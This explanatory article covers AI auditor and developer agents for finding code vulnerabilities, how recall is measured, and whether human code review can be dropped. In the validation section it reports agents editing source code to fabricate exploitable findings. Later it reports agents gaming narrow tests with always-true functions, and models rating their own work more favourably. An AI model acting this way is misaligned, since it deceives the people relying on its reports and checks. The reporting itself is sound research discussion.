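# Separate auditor and developer agents in software pipelines: how many vulnerabilities the auditors find, and whether people can stop reviewing the code

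## What an auditor-developer pipeline is and what recall measures

In an auditor-developer pipeline, one AI agent searches code for security vulnerabilities and another repairs those it reports. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as showing one customer's records to another. Software teams have long relied on code review to catch such flaws. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes this as a practice in which one or more of a programmer's colleagues inspect a proposed change before it joins the shared codebase. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that workflows with several agents are beginning to copy this division of roles, with one language model drafting code and another inspecting it. Whether people can then stop reviewing the code themselves depends largely on the auditor's recall, which is the share of the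 real vulnerabilities that it finds.

A language model on its own answers one prompt with one response. An agent runs the model in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, defines an agent as a system that observes the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a scanner, carries it out and reasons over the result before choosing the next one. The harness is the program that drives this loop and supplies the model's tools. The auditor agent reads code and reports vulnerabilities in it. The developer agent writes code, or changes it in response to the auditor's report.

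### One missing check, from writing to repair

Take an invented example. A shop's website lets customers log in and look at their orders, and the team asks the developer agent to let them open their invoices too. The agent proposes a code change (a pull request), which reviewers see as a diff, a listing of the lines that the change adds and removes. This one only adds lines, each marked with a plus sign:

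```
+ @app.get("/invoices/<number>")
+ @login_required
+ def show_invoice(number):
+     invoice = Invoice.find(number)
+     return render(invoice)
```

The first line gives the function a web address, the second requires a login, and the fourth fetches the invoice whose number appears in the address. No line checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, so anyone with an account can change 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and read another customer's invoice. The developer agent's tests still pass because each test logs in as a customer and opens that customer's own invoice.

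The auditor agent now receives the diff, the message describing the change, and access to the rest of the codebase. None of the five lines is wrong in itself, but the auditor opens the neighbouring function that displays orders and finds that it refuses requests for other people's orders. It concludes that invoices need the same rule and files a finding. At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, required each finding to contain a file path, a range of lines, the relevant code, a description of the vulnerability and steps to fix it. For the shop, the description would be roughly that the function does not check ownership, so any logged-in customer can read another customer's invoice by requesting its number.

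The finding goes back to the developer agent, which inserts two lines before the last one:

```
+     if invoice.customer != current_customer():
+         return refuse()
```

The auditor reads the new version, and the change is merged if the auditor finds no other problems. Some pipelines add a validator, another agent or program that tries to confirm or reject each finding. The strongest confirmation is a proof of concept, which is an input or program that triggers the vulnerability. In this example, a short script could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check whether the reply contains the second customer's name. The repaired code should refuse the same request.

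Two older techniques also search for vulnerabilities, and agents can use both as tools. Static analysis examines source code without executing it (*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, 2025), usually by looking for patterns that the tool's makers have marked as dangerous. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Neither suits the invoice flaw, because the website does not crash when it returns the wrong invoice, and a pattern-matching tool would need a rule stating that invoices have owners. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the static analyser CodeQL on real and reconstructed vulnerable changes. Its stock security rules applied to 21 of 31 cases, and it identified the vulnerability in none of them.

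### Why teams separate the two roles

If a single agent writes the invoice function and then reviews it, the problem is that its context still contains its own explanation of why the function is finished. The context is the text the model works from when it produces its next words. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend giving the reviewer only the diff, in a new session. The slides add that a new context is "not automatically smarter" but is useful because it is independent. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, gives another reason to keep contexts short, which is that the model's performance degrades as its context fills.

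The evidence for reviewing in a fresh context is thinner than the advice suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under several conditions. The reviews were scored by F1, which combines recall and precision into one percentage. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The fresh session's lead over the single review was not statistically significant, so the study supports a fresh session over a second review in the original one, but leaves open whether it beats a single review there. The study is a preprint by one author, who excluded one run because he could not verify its records, and the planted errors were general mistakes rather than vulnerabilities.

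The two agents also get different instructions, the developer to build a working invoice page and the auditor to look for security flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested how much the request matters, using 89 pieces of model-written code that a formal solver had proved vulnerable. The researchers asked the model that had written each piece to review it for security flaws. The models flagged 70 of the 89 (78.7%), so they could recognise many of the flaws they had written. But because every piece was vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) records a case in which a model wrote insecure code and attached the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

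Models can also favour their own work when they review it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) measured this in ten frontier models, on tasks that included approving pull requests. The models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation implied that it was their own. The bias was strongest for output that the model had just generated, and it shrank greatly or disappeared for work by other models or by people. An auditor that starts with only the diff does not see a conversation implying that it wrote the code.

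Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes several ways in which a reviewer can be independent. It may not see the writer's conversation, have no memory of earlier review rounds, not defer to the writer, or be a different model. An auditor that runs the developer agent's own model in a new session is not independent in the last sense, so it has the same training and may have the same blind spots.

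### Recall and precision

Suppose the shop's team wants to know how good its auditor is. It takes an old version of its codebase for which it has a list of 20 vulnerabilities, called the ground truth. The auditor, which has not seen the list, returns 25 findings, and the team compares them with the list.

| What the team counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the ground truth | 20 |
| Findings in the auditor's report | 25 |
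| Findings that match a distinct vulnerability (true positives) | 15 |
| Findings that match no vulnerability (counted as false positives) | 10 |
| Vulnerabilities that no finding matches (false negatives) | 5 |

Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities that the auditor found, and precision is the share of its findings that are real:

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 15 / 20 = 75%

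Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 15 / 25 = 60%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67% here. Only distinct vulnerabilities are counted, so five findings about the invoice function would still count as one.

When precision is low, the developer agent wastes time on false findings, ten of them in this example. Low recall leaves vulnerabilities in the code. The five that the auditor missed become escaped vulnerabilities unless a later stage or a person catches them. An auditor can score high on one measure and low on the other. If it files a single correct finding on this codebase, it has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. If it flags every function, it may reach full recall but produce a report that nobody can use.

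Many benchmarks simplify the count by giving each test one target. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, assembled 265 historical code changes, each with one target vulnerability, and computed

R = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₆₅) / 265,

where each d is 1 if the auditor found the target in that change and 0 if it did not. An empty report counts as 0, and so does a run that ends in an error. Recall in this form is the share of vulnerable changes in which the auditor found the known flaw; across the eight models tested it ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%.

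### Why the ground truth is never complete

Measuring recall requires knowing how many vulnerabilities there are to find, and nobody has a complete list for a large working codebase. Researchers therefore use vulnerabilities that have already been found and fixed. Yang and colleagues started with publicly reported ones and traced each to the change that introduced it. In most cases they then confirmed that a proof-of-concept exploit failed before that change, succeeded after it, and failed again after the fix. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used Airbnb's records of bug bounty reports from outside researchers, commissioned penetration tests, and tickets from its engineers. For their tests on whole repositories, they kept only vulnerabilities that were detectable immediately before the fix merged but not immediately after.

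Both methods leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from the ones in their set. If they are harder to spot, measured recall is too high. If the shop's codebase had contained ten more vulnerabilities that the team didn't know about and the auditor missed, true recall would have been 15 out of 30, or 50%.

The same gap means an unmatched finding may be real. In one of the Airbnb tests, the ticket described a leak of private messages through an endpoint, an address at which a service answers requests. The auditor did not find the leak but filed eight findings about missing authorisation checks on five related endpoints in the same service. All eight could be real, but the test still counted as a miss. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri therefore do not score unmatched findings as false positives, and they do not report precision.

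The shop's figures would also change if inspection showed that four of its ten unmatched findings were real. Precision would rise from 60% to 76% (19 of 25). The list of known vulnerabilities would grow to 24, and recall would rise to 79% (19 of 24), even though the auditor's report had not changed.

### Three ways to score a detection

The count of 15 also depends on what counts as a match. The loosest rule gives the auditor credit just for calling vulnerable code vulnerable. A stricter rule requires the auditor to identify the file, function or line that holds the flaw. The strictest requires it to identify the cause correctly, including what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates.

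Suppose the auditor had instead reported that the change to the invoice function is unsafe because the fourth line passes the number from the web address to the database unchecked, so an attacker could insert database commands. The verdict and the line are right, but the cause is wrong, since the shop's database library treats the number as plain data and ignores any commands in it. The developer agent acts on this misdiagnosis by adding a check that the invoice number consists of digits. The number 1042 passes that check, so customers can still read each other's invoices even though the tests pass.

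Real reports go wrong in the same way. In one case from the set that Yang and colleagues assembled, a nine-line change to the data-transfer tool curl left a request's path pointing into memory that the program releases when it closes the connection. All eight auditors reported a problem in the right file. Four of them described a leak, which is memory that a program fails to release, and the GPT models called the line a logic bug. A repair for a leak would make the program release memory, which would not stop it from using memory it had already released.

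A reviewer can even reach the right verdict without identifying the vulnerability. Chen and colleagues describe a change to an automation platform that let a user in one project resume a saved run from another, because the code never checked which project the run belonged to. The commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked the change, but for an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the vulnerability in place. Chen and colleagues therefore score the verdict, the identification of the flaw and the supporting evidence separately, and give full credit only when all three are correct.

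Missing checks are especially hard to diagnose because the auditor cannot cite an absent line. It has to show the code path that lacks the check and why one belongs there, for instance by pointing to a similar function that has one. That evidence may be in a file that the change didn't modify.

When a pipeline sends the auditor's report straight to a developer agent, the standard that matters is whether the report identifies the right cause, because there is no human reader who might find the real flaw despite a wrong diagnosis. This standard is also the hardest to score. No program can check a free-text explanation, so researchers generally use an LLM judge. The judge that Yang and colleagues used first writes down three to six conditions that separate the target flaw from similar bugs, then tests the findings against them, and finally confirms that the flaw is still present in the code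 under review. It agreed with a second judge model on 96.9% of 2,143 non-empty reports. The two judges disagreed on whether to credit a report on the curl change, which noted that the path pointed into the connection's memory but concluded that this was a leak.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri asked their judge, GPT-5.5, whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially mitigated the known vulnerability. This is close to what a developer agent needs from a report. However, they had not checked the judge's answers against human labels at scale, and GPT-5.5 was also one of the three models under test.

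## How the pipelines are built and where they lose vulnerabilities

The shop's pipeline consisted of an audit, a repair and a second audit. Pipelines for large codebases have more stages, because a model reading a whole repository in one session fills its context long before it finishes. A full pipeline builds a threat model, divides the audit into narrow tasks, searches the code, validates the findings and removes duplicates. It then passes the remaining findings to a developer agent for repair, re-tests the repaired code and merges it. Each stage works mainly from the previous stage's output, so a vulnerability that is missed or discarded early usually stays in the code.

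Two companies have described their pipelines in detail. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* explains its Security Lab's taskflows, which are files that list prompts for a model to work through in order. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes a system it has run on 128 of its own repositories.

### From threat model to search

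A threat model describes who might attack a program, which parts they can reach, and what the program already allows them to do. GitHub's pipeline has a model build this description of a repository in four tasks. The model divides the repository into components by function, lists the points where each component takes in untrusted input, adds details of the web addresses that lead there, and works out what an ordinary user is allowed to do. The pipeline stores the answers in a database for later tasks.

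Without a threat model, an auditor has trouble telling a vulnerability from a feature. If a command-line tool is meant to run any script its user types, an attacker who injects a command into it gains nothing new. But an error in the threat model can hide a real flaw. If the threat model for the shop's website described invoices as public, an auditor that followed it would dismiss the missing ownership check as intended behaviour.

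The next stage turns the threat model into a list of audit tasks. At GitHub, a model suggests types of vulnerability that each component is likely to contain. It sometimes began auditing its own suggestions, so the researchers told it not to. Cloudflare divides each repository into cells that pair an area of the code with a class of attack. Its system starts with about ten classes, such as injection and memory corruption, and the agents that map the repository can add others to suit the codebase. Each agent gets a job small enough to use less than 25% of its context window.

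For the shop, one cell might pair the order and invoice pages with access control. If no task covers that pair, probably no agent will look for the invoice flaw. Cloudflare therefore has another agent create new tasks for cells that have been searched little. A search agent that notices something suspicious outside its task can also start a sibling agent to investigate it.

During the search, GitHub's auditor starts with a fresh context and receives one suggestion along with the notes on the component. If it reports a vulnerability, it must give the files and lines involved and a realistic attack. The prompt also states that the suggestion may be wrong and that finding nothing is acceptable. In the chat application Rocket.Chat, the auditor found a login service that accepted any password. The function that compares passwords returns a promise, a placeholder for a result that arrives later.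 The login code tested the promise itself instead of waiting for the result, and JavaScript always treats a promise as true. To find the flaw, the auditor had to connect a function in one file with its use in another.

Cloudflare's search agents also compile fragments of a program and attack them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. The company reports that adding the sandbox improved quality more than any other change. The agents could also use the static analyser Semgrep, but in a month of runs they never did.

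Searches also vary from run to run. A single run of Cloudflare's early version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and it tended to find the simpler ones. GitHub reports that a second run sometimes gives entirely different results. Ordinary software faults can lose vulnerabilities too. Cloudflare found that a model provider's error message sometimes arrived as the text of a successful response, so the harness could record a failed search as a completed one with no findings. Its system now checks for such messages and repeats any search that returns nothing.

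### Validation and removal of duplicates

Cloudflare needed a validator because its search agents reported convincing but false findings. Some agents edited the source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the flaw they had created. Ordinary code first checks that the cited files exist and that the accompanying test and patch are well formed. A separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. Cloudflare treats a finding as fake unless it comes with a proof of concept that runs against the original code.

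Surviving findings go to a second system, which runs on a different model so that no model does the final check on its own work. An agent in this system checks whether each flaw still exists in the latest code and whether an attacker could reach it in production.

Duplicates are hard to find because 10,000 findings make about 50 million pairs, too many for a language model to compare. Cloudflare uses ordinary code to shortlist findings that share files, functions or unusual words, and an agent then decides whether a single fix would resolve several of them. A wrong decision can leave a vulnerability unfixed. If the agent merged the invoice flaw with a similar one on a receipts page, the developer agent might repair only the receipts page and close both findings.

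The two companies published counts for each stage:

| Stage | GitHub | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Initial suggestions or findings | 1,003 | 20,799 |
| Left after the audit or validation | 139 | 12,057 |
| After adding another harness's findings | n/a | 13,841 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 91 | 8,399 |
| Judged worth acting on | 19 | 7,245 |

The columns measure different things. GitHub's 1,003 suggestions were guesses, made before any audit, about what each component might contain, while Cloudflare's 20,799 were already findings. In the last row, people chose GitHub's 19 and agents chose Cloudflare's 7,245. GitHub's researchers rejected 20 of their 91 as false positives and 52 as too minor to report. They later built an automatic filter that removed about half of the minor findings but also marked down a couple of borderline vulnerabilities that the team had reported.

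These counts show how much each stage discards, but not how many real vulnerabilities that includes. Cloudflare makes no claim about recall because it has no complete list of the real vulnerabilities.

### What the auditor hands over

A finding passes between stages as a structured record, so that the next agent does not have to extract the facts from an essay. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVELIO*, publish the full format used by their pipeline, Revelio. It looks for memory-safety errors in C and C++ programs, such as reading beyond the end of the space reserved for some data. The main fields are these, with the paper's own example of a flaw in an image parser:

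| Field | Example | What the next stage uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A crafted length may exceed the size of the buffer | Working out how to trigger the flaw |
| Type of error | Out-of-bounds read | Working out how to trigger the flaw |
| File and supporting lines | src/parser.c | Finding the relevant code |
| Function | parse_chunk | Finding test programs that can reach it |
| Test programs | parser_driver | Choosing what to run |
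| Expected detector | AddressSanitizer | Choosing the tool that should register the error |
| Severity, confidence, reachability | High, 0.82, true | Deciding which findings to test first |

The receiving agent in Revelio tries to trigger the flaw, but a developer agent has to remove it and so needs somewhat different information. Cloudflare requires each finding to identify the attacker and the security boundary the attack crosses. For the invoice flaw, the attacker would be any logged-in customer, and the boundary would be the one between customers' accounts. Cloudflare also requires each confirmed finding to include a working test and a proposed patch.

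Cloudflare's repair agent rewrites the patch and test to match the repository's style, then checks that the test fails before the patch is applied and passes afterwards. If the test still fails with the patch, or a wider test run shows that the patch has broken something else, the system blocks the change and alerts a person. The repair agent never merges its own work, and a person must review every change. A passing test shows that one particular attack no longer works, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is gone.

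Cloudflare's full scan of a complex repository can take hours, and the longest took just over 14. Cloudflare therefore runs full scans periodically and recommends smaller harnesses for checking individual code changes. GitHub's taskflows have no developer agent. GitHub's researchers check the findings by hand and report them to the projects.

### Critics, dialogues and executable proof

Most research prototypes stop after reporting vulnerabilities, and they differ mainly in how they check a suspected one. GPTLens was originally built for programs that run on blockchains. *MAVUL* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having several auditors, which each name possible vulnerabilities, and a critic, which scores them for correctness, severity and the profit an attacker could make. VulTrial imitates a court. A security researcher alleges vulnerabilities in the code, the code's author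 defends it, a moderator summarises the arguments, and a review board gives a verdict.

In MAVUL, built by Li, Joshi and colleagues, the checker can send the auditor back to look again. The auditor, called the analyst, examines a function and can look up its callers and the functions it calls. It returns a verdict, a vulnerability type and an explanation. The checker, called the architect, then reads the analyst's full reasoning. If it disagrees, it must identify the mistake, cite evidence and tell the analyst what to do next. The exchange can last up to three rounds. Li and colleagues made the architect neutral after finding that a hostile one objected to details even when it accepted the conclusion. They report that extra rounds reduced the number of missed vulnerabilities.

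The comparison used 200 pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its repaired counterpart. The published outcomes imply that GPTLens identified the known flaw in 35.5% of the vulnerable versions, MAVUL in 23.0% and VulTrial in 17.0%. GPTLens also raised the most false alarms on repaired versions. MAVUL was right about both versions most often, but still in only 17.5% of pairs. All three systems ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current auditors. The more useful result is that the system with the highest recall also raised the most false alarms.

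*VulAgent* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) replaces general argument with specific checks. Specialist agents first mark suspicious operations, and another agent turns each suspicion into a hypothesis that lists the conditions an attack needs to work and the path the attacker's data would take. For example, if a function copies text into a space of fixed size, the hypothesis would require the text to be too long for that space. The validator discards the hypothesis if it finds that an earlier function rejects anything over 256 characters and the space can hold that much.

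Revelio goes further and accepts only the result of running the program as evidence. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each file and proposes possible flaws. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then takes the most promising ones and tries to write an input that triggers each. The program runs with a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory operations. Revelio reports a vulnerability only if the sanitizer detects an error again in a separate run that the agent does not control.

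Hou and colleagues tested this on 100 projects, each with one known vulnerability. Revelio found 69 of them, compared with 53 for Claude Code, 39 for OpenAI's Codex and 31 for a research agent called Sorcar. It had no false positives, while between 28% and 60% of the other agents' claims were invalid. In a smaller test using the same model, recall was 60% when a prompt described the procedure and 80% when the harness enforced it. Revelio also found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects that had undergone automated fuzzing for five to eight years.

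The agents reached 69% with help that a working auditor would not have. To save money, the researchers pointed every agent to the file that contained the known flaw. In a scan of a whole repository, the limited number of confirmation attempts might go to suspected flaws in other files instead. The method also depends on errors that a sanitizer can detect, and the invoice flaw causes none.

Hou and colleagues write that two commercial tools, OpenAI's Aardvark and Anthropic's Claude Security, appear to use similar methods. OpenAI reports that its tool detects 92% of known and synthetic vulnerabilities, but Hou and colleagues found no details of the test that produced that number.

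In *QRS* (Tsigkourakos and Patsakis, 2026), one agent writes queries for the static analyser CodeQL, and a second reviews the results. The reviewer can accept a finding, reject it, or mark it for manual review if it seems likely but the attack is too complicated to establish with certainty. A third agent reassesses the evidence in a clean context, and human experts read all the final reports.

The designs therefore set quite different conditions for a finding to survive:

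| Design | Who checks a finding | What it needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's taskflows | A model in a new context, then people | A realistic attack, with files and lines |
| Cloudflare's harness | A separate agent, then a different model | A working test on the original code |
| GPTLens | A critic | A high enough score |
| VulTrial | A code author, a moderator and a review board | A verdict of valid, severe and in need of immediate repair |
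| MAVUL | An architect | The architect's agreement, or the analyst's insistence after three rounds |
| VulAgent | Agents that check conditions and paths | No contradicted condition and no effective safeguard on the path |
| Revelio | A sanitizer | A reproducible memory error |
| QRS | Two further agents, then human experts | Evidence that the attack is possible |

### Why losses at each stage multiply

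Before a vulnerability reaches the developer agent, the auditor has to read the code that contains it, suspect something, and explain the cause correctly. The validator then has to keep the finding. Recall for the whole pipeline is the product of four rates:

R = r × s × e × k

Here r is the share of vulnerabilities whose code the auditor reads, s is the share of those that it suspects, e is the share of the suspected ones that it explains correctly, and k is the share of the correctly explained ones that the validator keeps. Suppose the rates are 95%, 85%, 90% and 90%:

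R = 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.65

The pipeline misses about a third of the vulnerabilities, even though each stage keeps most of those that reach it. Out of 1,000 vulnerabilities, the auditor would read the code containing 950, suspect about 808 and explain about 727 correctly, and the validator would keep about 654.

Each rate in the formula applies only to the vulnerabilities that survived the previous stage, so the formula does not assume that the stages are independent. For the same reason, a team cannot multiply a validator's score on easy, well-known bugs by the recall of an auditor that finds subtle ones. The validator may well reject subtle findings more often.

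In this example, a perfect validator would raise recall only from 65% to 73%, because 27% of the vulnerabilities never reach it in a usable form and it can only reject findings. It can still improve precision. Suppose the validator receives the 727 correct findings along with 1,000 false ones, and removes 80% of the false findings and 10% of the correct ones. Precision rises from 42% to 77%, while recall falls from 73% to 65%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that VulAgent's validator cannot recover vulnerabilities that the earlier agents overlooked, and that it may reject real ones when the code it has retrieved lacks the evidence for them.

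One of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the second loss. They told three systems which type of flaw to look for in each function, which removed much of the search and left mainly the judgement. Half the functions were vulnerable and half were repaired versions, so recall can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates. A model that judged each function directly recognised about 73% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 49% of the repaired ones. Those figures fell to 58% and 40% with VulTrial's debate, and to 43% and 20% with VulAgent's validation. The systems judged whole functions, so some correct verdicts may have been reached for the wrong reason.

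### What happened when a better auditor joined a debate

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) reports a more direct test. Its auditor, Creed, uses a single prompt that makes the model work out what a function does, what its developer must have assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable, and when it could fail. One function for cancelling payments checked only that the payment belonged to the right website. Creed inferred that the developer had assumed this check was enough to authorise the cancellation, and rejected the assumption because a user of the same website could cancel someone else's payment.

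Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 vulnerable functions from 45 projects, in ten programming languages. All the vulnerabilities became public between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the tests. A system got credit only if its explanation matched the public description and the fix. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge the matches and rechecked every one it accepted.

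Creed received credit for 39 of the 50. The researchers traced the 11 misses to their causes, which gives us numbers for most of the formula. The vulnerable function was in Creed's input every time, so r was 100%. Creed failed to identify the relevant operation in three cases, leaving 47 of 50 (94%). In five more, it got the assumption or the way it could fail wrong, leaving 42 of 47 (89%). It then left one correct finding out of its report, leaving 41 of 42 (98%). The product is 82%, or 41 of 50. The official figure is lower, at 78%, because the judge wrongly rejected two correct findings.

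Finding some of the missed vulnerabilities required knowledge that was not in the code. In one application, users without permission to download a file were not supposed to share it either. Creed had only the function to work from, which did not include that rule. A good threat model could have supplied that rule.

The researchers then put Creed into VulTrial in place of the agent that makes the initial accusations, and kept VulTrial's other three agents. The table also includes a simple expert prompt, because VulTrial's usual first agent works in much the same way:

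| System | Known vulnerabilities found, out of 50 | Findings to read for each one found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple expert prompt | 27 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial with its usual first agent | 21 | 3.3 |
| Creed alone | 39 | 7.9 |
| VulTrial with Creed as its first agent | 18 | 2.8 |

Adding the debate cut the total number of findings from 310 to about 50, and a person would have far fewer to read for each known vulnerability. But the system found less than half as many of those vulnerabilities as Creed did alone. If Creed found the same 39 inside VulTrial as it did alone, the other agents discarded at least 21 of them, which would put k at no more than 46%.

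Most of the loss seems to have happened in the debate, since a much better first agent led to a slightly worse final result. Liu and Böhme instead say the experiment confirmed that systems of this kind miss subtle bugs before the debate begins. The drop from 39 to 18 is hard to put down to chance, but the gap between 21 and 18 is too small to show that Creed made VulTrial worse.

The study does not establish why the debate rejected so many correct findings. One possible reason is that Creed often reports flaws that depend on how other code calls the function, which agents cannot check when they see only the function. Some of the other rejected findings may also have been real vulnerabilities. When the researchers inspected the first finding in each of Creed's 50 reports, 23 matched the known vulnerability and another 14 were real vulnerabilities they had not been looking for.

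A pipeline can avoid some of these losses if later stages can reopen the search. MAVUL's architect does this by sending the analyst back to the code. Cloudflare's system creates new search tasks for neglected areas and rewrites the prompts of queued tasks when earlier searches have failed. These measures raise r, s and e, which a stricter validator cannot do.

### What filtering did to 8,827 detections

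The security company Theori, which sells automated penetration testing, had AI coding agents build 28 applications and scanned them with its own platform. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, the agents used five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They built some applications from a specification and some from a casual request, and rewrote others from old code.

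The scans produced 8,827 detections. Theori merged the duplicates and built proofs of concept for the rest, which left 434 confirmed findings, or 4.9% of the detections. The other 95% includes both duplicates and detections that failed confirmation. Help Net Security does not report how many there were of each, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The most common confirmed flaws, at 21%, let an attacker exhaust a server's resources, for instance by requesting an unlimited number of records at once. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, said models still struggle with these flaws because they require understanding the system's limits, such as how many requests it should handle. Flaws like the shop's, which give users access to other people's data, made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in a rewritten content management system. Large applications have to apply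 the same access rule in hundreds of places, and each rewrite left a few gaps.

For a developer agent, 434 confirmed findings are far more useful than 8,827 raw ones, because each confirmed finding comes with evidence that the flaw is real. But requiring a working exploit would have removed any real vulnerability that Theori could not exploit, along with the false alarms. Help Net Security reports no independent list of the vulnerabilities in the 28 applications, so the 434 could be most of them or a small part.

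## Three views on whether people must review the code

A team with a list of findings like Theori's 434 knows what to repair, but it still has to decide whether a person must read the code before it ships. Some researchers and engineers say that agents can take over the inspection, and others say that a person must approve the code. A third group distrusts any verdict based on reading, whether by a person or an agent, and wants to run the code or prove properties of it instead.

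### Agents can replace human inspection

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the fullest case for replacing human reviewers. He is a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and he draws on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. His argument runs as follows:

1. Code review has four goals, which are to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge within the team and keep everyone aware of how the codebase is changing. Agents can meet all four faster and more cheaply than people.
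2. A person who reads agent-written code adds little assurance. The code looks plausible and its tests pass, so the reviewer approves it without close study.
3. Human review cannot keep up. Agents produce more changes, people's capacity to read them stays the same, and the queue grows.
4. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. Meanwhile, the defects that only a person would catch become fewer as agents improve.

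An independent agent should review routine changes, and a person should step in only when the agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

Monperrus treats small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring as routine. The shop's invoice page is a small feature, so an agent's approval would be enough unless the team had classed access to customer data as high-risk.

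The third premise is hard to dispute, but the others have weaker support. For the first, Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported problems in Python projects, and says the best agents resolve more than 80% of them. Those problems have already been described, whereas an auditor has to notice ones that nobody has reported. For the second, he cites a 2015 paper's conclusion that code reviews at Microsoft do not find deep errors in logic. That paper is older than coding agents, so it cannot show how reviewers treat code that agents wrote. The fourth depends on how many defects agents miss and how many of those a person would catch, and Monperrus gives no figure for either. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, although repeated runs at Cloudflare and GitHub found different bugs.

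He answers five objections to his own position. One is that a model may miss a defect and approve the change without any sign of doubt, whereas an unsure human reviewer would usually speak up. He proposes requiring several agents, perhaps running on different models, to agree before a change goes through, and training reviewing agents to abstain when unsure. Agreement helps only if at least one agent detects the flaw, so four auditors that all miss the missing ownership check would still approve the invoice page.

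Another objection is that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to introduce. Monperrus would leave security approval to models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities, and he cites reports that recent models outperform traditional static analysers. But a model that outperforms a static analyser can still miss the same kinds of flaw as the model that wrote the code.

He acknowledges that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, and that human reviewers do not have this problem. The problem matters most to projects that accept changes from strangers.

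The remaining objections are that architecture and ethics need human judgement. Monperrus replies that reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface defects and style. He would have teams judge architecture in design documents and dedicated reviews, and consider ethical questions when they set requirements and monitor the released product. He would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally answerable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

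That last exception could apply to many changes. Creed missed the file-sharing flaw because the rule was not in the code it received. An agent that was not given a rule cannot flag a change that depends on it, so somebody else has to notice that the exception applies.

### Teams that merge code nobody has read

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI started with an empty repository and let the company's coding agent, Codex, write everything in it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that after five months the repository held about a million lines of code and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. He estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Codex reviews each change it makes, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. People may read a change before it is merged but do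 not have to, and Codex often merges its own changes.

In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happens after the merge. He compares his position to that of a technical lead in a 500-person organisation, who reads a sample of the code to learn where people are struggling. A person still creates each release, and a person must approve a basic test of the app before the team distributes it.

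The team also had to make its reviewing agents less demanding. At first, the writing agent accepted every comment, and some changes never reached a final version. The engineers then told the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor problems, and they let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. These instructions help changes get merged, but they may lower recall, because a reviewer that favours merging will probably report fewer doubtful findings, including real ones.

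Lopopolo warns that the results depend on the repository's structure and tools, and that other teams should not expect them without a similar investment. He does not know how well the architecture will stay coherent over several years. He told Latent Space that the product is an app rather than infrastructure with strict reliability targets, and that the team had no old code to work around.

StrongDM has applied the idea to security software that controls who can get into which systems. Its AI team's rules include "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and its constraints, and agents do the rest.

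The team first tried to rely on ordinary tests, but the agents learned to pass narrow ones with shortcuts such as a function that always returns "true". It therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase so that the agents could not fit the code to them. A language model judges the results, and the team calculates a score that it calls satisfaction:

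satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs of all scenarios

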